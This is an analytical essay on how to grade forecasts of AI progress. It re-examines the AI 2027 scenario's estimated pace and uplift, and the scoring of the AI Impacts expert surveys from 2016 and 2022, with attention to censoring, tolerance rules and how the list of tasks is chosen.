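Another part of the average is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research. On the AI Futures Project blog, the authors say they are very uncertain about its level. After publishing the scenario, they decided they had overestimated uplift in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start. Suppose a scenario predicts that uplift will rise from 1.3 to 1.6, and the authors later estimate that it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. There was no gain from the original starting value, but the gain from the revised one was two thirds of what the scenario predicted. The low grade for uplift therefore comes partly from overestimating the starting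 value and only partly from overestimating the speed of progress.

The authors calculate a new date by dividing the scenario's remaining time by the pace. An event set for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would come after about 32 months at a pace of 65%, around the end of 2027. This assumes that the pace stays at 65%. The authors used later dates because they expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

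In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Progress may have caught up somewhat, but the new estimate and the earlier one don't cover the same predictions. The update dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where SWE-bench Verified had been one of the scenario's clearest shortfalls. The update also introduced separate estimates of uplift for public and internal AI systems. Checking whether the pace really rose would require applying one method to the same predictions at both dates.

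The next revision moved further towards fast progress and put AI ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on one measure. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This tail probability corresponds to more than 4.6 bits of surprise.

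The estimate concerns the speed of research, not what a finished system can do, and the authors warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders can't fully check METR's work either, because some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions were redacted. On another measure, the scenario looks far too fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares it with OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company and finds that the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies.

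AI progress can be slower than in AI 2027 without falling short of what its authors expected. At the scenario's pace, a superhuman coder (roughly, an AI that makes a company's human programmers unnecessary) arrives in March 2027. Lifland, who helped write the scenario, had a median forecast of 2030, so he expected progress to be slower than the scenario.

The expert panel's median forecast for METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. According to the AI Futures Project, a central path at the scenario's speed reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the same date. Any result between these figures would mean that the panel's median was too low and the scenario's figure too high. A horizon of eight hours, for example, would be more than twice the panel's median and one fifteenth of the scenario's figure. The range is wider under the group's newer model, where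 a path at the scenario's speed reaches about a year.

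## Which forecasts enter the count

The survey that AI Impacts ran in May and June 2016 suits a complete count because two people have published grades for all 32 of its milestones. It also shows how much a tally depends on which forecasts have fallen due. A count made too early can be entirely one-sided even if the forecasts were sound.

### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

Grace and colleagues wrote the questions after interviewing machine learning researchers. They asked a random subset of respondents about each milestone, in one case only 24 people. Levermore used only the answers of respondents who had to name years. If those respondents made up about half of each subset, some of his medians come from about a dozen people.

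Those answers implied about nine achievements by early 2023. He counted ten, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, so the researchers may have expected slightly too much of AI or far too little.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score for the forecasts. He read each forecast at 5.5 years and rounded it down to the nearest probability in the survey. A milestone with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten therefore counts as 10%. He rounded forecasts below 10% up to 10%.

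| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Reached | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

The errors add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21, the score in one version of his post. The other version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023), gives 0.19. Changing one of the six unlikely achievements to "not reached" would produce 0.19, but both versions count ten achievements, so why they differ is unclear. If he had counted the school essay as reached, as Alexander does, the score would be 0.24. Giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, so counting that one disputed essay would remove most of the researchers' advantage over this baseline.

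Levermore tested whether the researchers knew which milestones AI would reach first. He shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got a score of 0.31, worse than the real forecasts' 0.21. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers did know. But he shuffled only once. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about 11% of shuffles score at least as well as the real forecasts, so the evidence is weaker than his single shuffle suggests.

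His impression is that AI moved faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Readers can check this by interpolating between the 10%, 50% and 90% years in his table to estimate each milestone's chance of being reached within 5.5 years, then adding up the chances.

| Milestones | Number | Expected by early 2023 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
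| Everything else | 22 | 5.1 | 9 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

The total came out right because two errors cancelled. The researchers expected about four achievements in games and robotics and saw one, the poker milestone. In the other subjects they expected five and saw nine. Levermore noticed this pattern after grading, and anyone looking for a way to divide the forecasts into opposite errors can often find one. Still, games and robotics are an obvious category, and the gaps are large for such short lists.

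### Six early, six late

Alexander compared the date each milestone arrived with the researchers' median forecast. He reports that six came earlier than expected and six later, and concludes that the researchers got the overall pace "just right". His table gives the dates, so we can repeat the count under different rules.

| Rule | Early | On time | Late | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dates | 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
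| One year's tolerance for every milestone | 6 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| One year's tolerance only for milestones that AI reached | 6 | 5 | 6 | 15 |

With exact dates, late arrivals outnumber early ones, which suggests that the researchers overestimated AI. A year's tolerance for every milestone reverses the balance.

Three milestones account for most of the change. AI learned to group unfamiliar objects, sort long lists and answer simple factual questions six months to a year after the median dates. Alexander gives most dates only to the year, so rounding could explain gaps that small, and some tolerance is reasonable. But the same tolerance should apply to tasks that AI hadn't yet done. The median date was 2022 for phone banking and 2023 for amateur-level translation, so neither was more than a year overdue when he graded them. The third rule counts both as late, and it is the only one of the three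 that reproduces his count of six.

Alexander and Levermore agree on 31 of the 32 grades and differ only on the school essay. Alexander's own tables are inconsistent on two other milestones. His table for the 2016 survey dates making a video from a new angle to 2021 and transcribing speech as well as a person to 2022, but his table for the 2022 survey marks both as not yet achieved. If the second table is right, the number of early arrivals falls from six to four. The tally is then four early and eight late with exact dates, or four early and four late with a year's tolerance throughout.

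Comparing early arrivals with late ones has a larger problem. All six early milestones had a median date of 2026. In 2023, a milestone with that median could be early or still open, but not late. Eleven other milestones had medians of 2023 or earlier, and none arrived early. Two arrived in the predicted year, eight were late by exact dates, and translation was still open in the year it was due.

So Alexander's even balance combines two lopsided groups, and it depends on how many milestones of each kind the survey contained. Counting only the eleven that had fallen due can also mislead. If researchers sometimes misjudge how hard a task is, the tasks they expect soonest will include many that they wrongly thought easy, such as playing the video game Angry Birds. Those tasks will tend to be late even if the researchers aren't generally optimistic.

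### Nine early, none late

AI Impacts asked the same 32 questions again between June 12 and August 3, 2022. Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the new respondents expected, and none that came late or on time. He contrasts this "exceptionally poor" round with the successful one in 2016.

However, he graded the survey in 2023, and the earliest median date in his table for 2022 is 2024, so none of the 32 milestones could have been late by then. If AI had reached only one of them, the tally would have been one early and none late, which would also have looked entirely one-sided.

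Censoring is the gap in the data that results from counting before the slower outcomes have had time to occur. Suppose 100 milestones each have a median forecast of five years, the forecasts are sound, and every milestone that remains has the same chance of arriving each year. The expected share that has arrived after t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/5), which is 12.9% after one year.

| Years since the forecast | Reached early | Reached late | Overdue | Not yet due | Early share of those reached |
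|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 100% |
| 3 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 100% |
| 6 | 50 | 6 | 44 | 0 | 89% |
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 67% |
| 20 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 0 | 53% |

After one year, about 13 milestones have arrived, all of them early, although nobody has made a mistake. Every arrival is early until the fifth year. Even after that, someone who counts only the milestones AI has reached will find too many early ones, because the count leaves out overdue milestones that AI hasn't reached yet. At ten years, two thirds of the arrivals are early, while the full set has 50 early and 50 late.

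The correction is to compare the number of arrivals with the number the forecasters expected by the grading date. In the example, they expected 13 after one year and 13 arrived, so there was no surprise. If 26 had arrived, AI would have been ahead of the forecasts, and whoever was counting could have known this four years before the earliest median date. Levermore made this comparison for the 2016 survey.

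Alexander gives medians but not the full forecasts for the 2022 survey, so the expected number has to be estimated. He reports that eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If the chances of the other milestones were also no higher than 10% by early 2023, the researchers expected about three of the 32 at most. Nine had arrived, so there is still an upward surprise after the correction.

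A second check doesn't depend on when somebody grades the survey. If the forecasts are sound, only about one milestone in ten, or about three of the 32, will ever arrive before its 10% date. Eight did so within a year. If the milestones were unrelated, sound forecasts would produce at least eight early arrivals about 1% of the time.

The milestones were related, though, and some had already been reached when the forecasts were made. By Alexander's dates, AI reached the poker milestone in 2019 and learned to group unfamiliar objects and write simple Python code in 2021. AI Impacts kept these questions so that the list would match the one from 2016. Without them, six early arrivals remain, five or six of which came before their 10% date. Sound forecasts for the remaining 29 milestones would eventually produce about three arrivals before the 10% date. If the milestones were independent, six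 or more would happen by chance about 6% of the time. But Alexander's judges credited five of the six to ChatGPT, so most of the evidence comes from one product.

ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Their error may have little to do with the pace of progress. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a laboratory could do it within a year, so all five were already feasible when the researchers answered, and the right answer was zero years. AI had done three other tasks before the survey, so the researchers were wrong about what AI could do at the time for at least eight of the nine "early" milestones.

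Alexander considers a more charitable explanation for the first three, that respondents saw an achieved milestone on the list and assumed they had misunderstood the question. The ChatGPT milestones are a useful comparison because no public system had reached them yet. Respondents placed those several years away too, so confusion probably isn't the full explanation.

He also finds a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did. Censoring affects this figure too. In 2023 AI had not yet achieved most of the tasks, so nobody could know their order.

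### When every new survey looks too cautious

Repeating a survey can make censoring permanent. Alexander calculated that the researchers' typical median date moved later by three years between 2016 and 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the next round, in October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of the dates were still years away. Anyone who always grades the newest survey after about a year will find early arrivals and hardly any late ones, however good the forecasts are.

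Slow publication has a similar effect. The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but respondents had answered it in December 2024, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Portfolio covers the broad questions but not the individual milestones. The date by which the researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people had moved from 2047 to 2042.

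If the fourth survey also repeated the milestone questions, some of those forecasts were already out of date when they were published. Under the assumptions of the invented example, about 22 of 100 five-year milestones would be reached in 21 months. A reader in September 2026 would have seen that about a fifth of the milestones in the forecasts had already been achieved, and might easily have concluded that the experts were far too cautious. The counter should therefore date each forecast by when people answered.

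### The forecasts that fell due in 2026

Fifteen of the 2016 milestones had a median forecast of ten years, which put them in mid-2026. That date has passed, so these milestones can count as late as well as early. If the medians were sound, AI should have reached about half of the fifteen by then.

According to both Levermore's grades and Alexander's first table, AI had reached six milestones by early 2023: making a video from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions without a definite answer, and explaining moves in a game. All six therefore count as early.

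The other nine need evidence from after 2023, which neither grading contains. They enter this count as unclear, because AI may well have since reached a milestone that it had missed in 2023. The table gives the part of each milestone's wording that a grader would have to check, and the median that Grace and colleagues calculated by pooling answers to the survey's two ways of asking.

| Unclear milestone | What the wording requires | Pooled median |
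|---|---|---|
| Translate speech in a new language | The system learns the language only from subtitled films | 10 years |
| Read text aloud | An expert listener can't tell the recording from a voice actor's | 9 years |
| Play a random computer game | It plays like a human novice after less than ten minutes, even if the game is difficult | 12.4 years |
| Play all Atari games | It beats professional testers without knowledge of the particular game | 8.8 years |
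| Run a 5 km city race | A two-legged robot beats the fastest human runners | 11.8 years |
| Assemble any Lego set | The robot's hardware isn't specialized for the job | 8.4 years |
| Compose a pop song | The audio is good enough to reach the US Top 40 | 11.4 years |
| Imitate a particular artist | Experienced listeners can't tell the song from a new one by the artist | 10.8 years |
| Find the laws of a virtual world | The system writes out the equations after spending time in that world | 14.8 years |

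Graders could disagree about several of these forecasts even with good evidence. A song could be "good enough" for the Top 40 without entering the chart, or could enter it because people were curious about the machine that made it. A robot might win a race on a closed track rather than through city streets.

The count for the fifteen is thus between 6 and 15, or between 4 and 15 if the two milestones that Alexander graded both ways are also unclear. If the medians were sound and the milestones independent, the expected count would be 7.5, with a 30% chance of six or fewer, a 6% chance of four or fewer, and about a 2% chance of twelve or more. The evidence that researchers overestimated AI will therefore be weak even if none of the nine unclear milestones was met, while six or more met would be fairly strong evidence that they underestimated it.

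The pooled medians give a different due date for almost every milestone. They put only nine of the fifteen due by the end of 2026, and AI had reached five of those nine by 2023. The due dates for the other six milestones range from early 2027, for imitating an artist, to 2031, for working out the laws of a virtual world. A grader who uses the pooled medians but treats the whole group as due in 2026 will record some milestones as late before they are due.

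By the answers that Levermore used, 28 of the 32 median dates in the 2016 survey had passed by mid-2026. If we interpolate again and count a milestone as 90% likely once its 90% date has passed, the researchers' forecasts add up to about 18 expected achievements in ten years. A new grading of the full list should be compared with that number. Finding 14 would mean that AI had achieved less than the researchers expected, even though 14 is at least three more than either grader found in 2023.

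The answers given as probabilities can now be counted too, because the first date they covered, ten years ahead, has arrived. Levermore left them out because none of the dates had arrived at the time. They are more convenient for 2026 than the answers given in years, since they state the probability directly, but the two wordings can produce quite different forecasts. The wording that asked for years implies a 50% chance of a Top 40 song within ten years, while the wording that asked for a probability produced a median of 27.5%. Levermore compared ten milestones and found that the probability wording pointed to later dates for five, the same date for three and earlier dates for two. Using the probability answers may therefore put the expected total somewhat below 18.

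Only four milestones had medians after 2026, and until those dates pass they can produce only upward surprises. One is matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for university students. The researchers' median forecast was 2051 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 survey. If an AI did this in 2026, it would be 25 years early by the 2016 survey but one year early by the 2022 survey. If someone averages the misses in years, this one milestone could account for most of the total.

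### Who picks the tasks

A count can depend on how somebody drew up the list of forecasts, even if it includes every forecast on the list and grades each at the right time. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues interviewed in 2016 were thinking about the research of that period, and several questions refer to it directly. For example, the question about the board game Go allows an AI only as many practice games as a top player has had. According to the question, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

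Ten of the 32 milestones were about playing games or controlling robots. Because AI fell short of the forecasts in those subjects and exceeded them elsewhere, a different mix of milestones would have changed the overall result. The next table keeps each group's average forecast and success rate as they were in early 2023 and changes only the number of milestones in each group.

| Games and robots | Everything else | Expected by early 2023 | Reached |
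|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 (the actual survey) | 22 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 28 | 8 | 12 |

The same researchers would seem to have overestimated AI by four milestones if they had been asked 20 questions about games and robots, and to have underestimated it by four milestones if they had been asked only four such questions.

The mix of tasks changes between surveys. The 2023 survey had 39 tasks, seven more than the year before. None of the new tasks is a game, and five concern software or AI research, such as building a website that processes payments, fixing a security flaw and adapting a language model without help. The update is sensible because these tasks matter more than games like Angry Birds, but totals from the two lists aren't comparable.

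Organizers of other surveys also choose what interests them. For its 2026 survey with AI Digest, AI Futures Project concentrated on the developments it thought "most important to track". People tend to track subjects that are advancing, so a list chosen this way may contain more fast-improving tasks than one drawn up without regard to recent news. That could inflate the count of upward surprises, but only if forecasters don't allow for it. Forecasters also know which subjects are advancing, and may expect too much of them.

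Tasks also drop off lists. A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them, and organizers replace it with a harder one. If the old forecasts are dropped with it, the count loses some of AI's quickest successes. Other tasks drop off because laboratories lose interest. Nobody publishes new scores, so the question becomes hard to grade, and the count may lose a forecast that was too optimistic.

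Suppose a list has 20 forecasts, of which ten came true early and ten came true late or not at all. Removing six saturated tests from the early group would look like routine tidying, and it would leave four early and ten late. Removing six abandoned tasks from the late group instead would look just as routine, and it would leave ten early and four late.

The missed forecast for Angry Birds is hard to interpret. Respondents in both 2016 and 2022 expected AI to reach this milestone sooner than almost any other, but AI still hadn't reached it when Alexander wrote. It is the only 2016 milestone that he counts as missing its 90% date. But respondents were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to attempt a task. If no well-funded laboratory made a serious attempt, the forecast may have been right about AI's ability, and the grade "late" may reflect a lack of interest. A careful count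 would mark the forecast unclear and give the total with and without it.

AI Impacts avoided the worst of these problems by keeping all the 2016 tasks in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, whether or not AI had already done them. Anyone adding tasks can also keep the original ones and report the additions as a separate list. The seven tasks added in 2023 were first forecast seven years after the others, so if someone grades both lists on the same day, fewer of the new tasks will have had time to miss their forecast dates.
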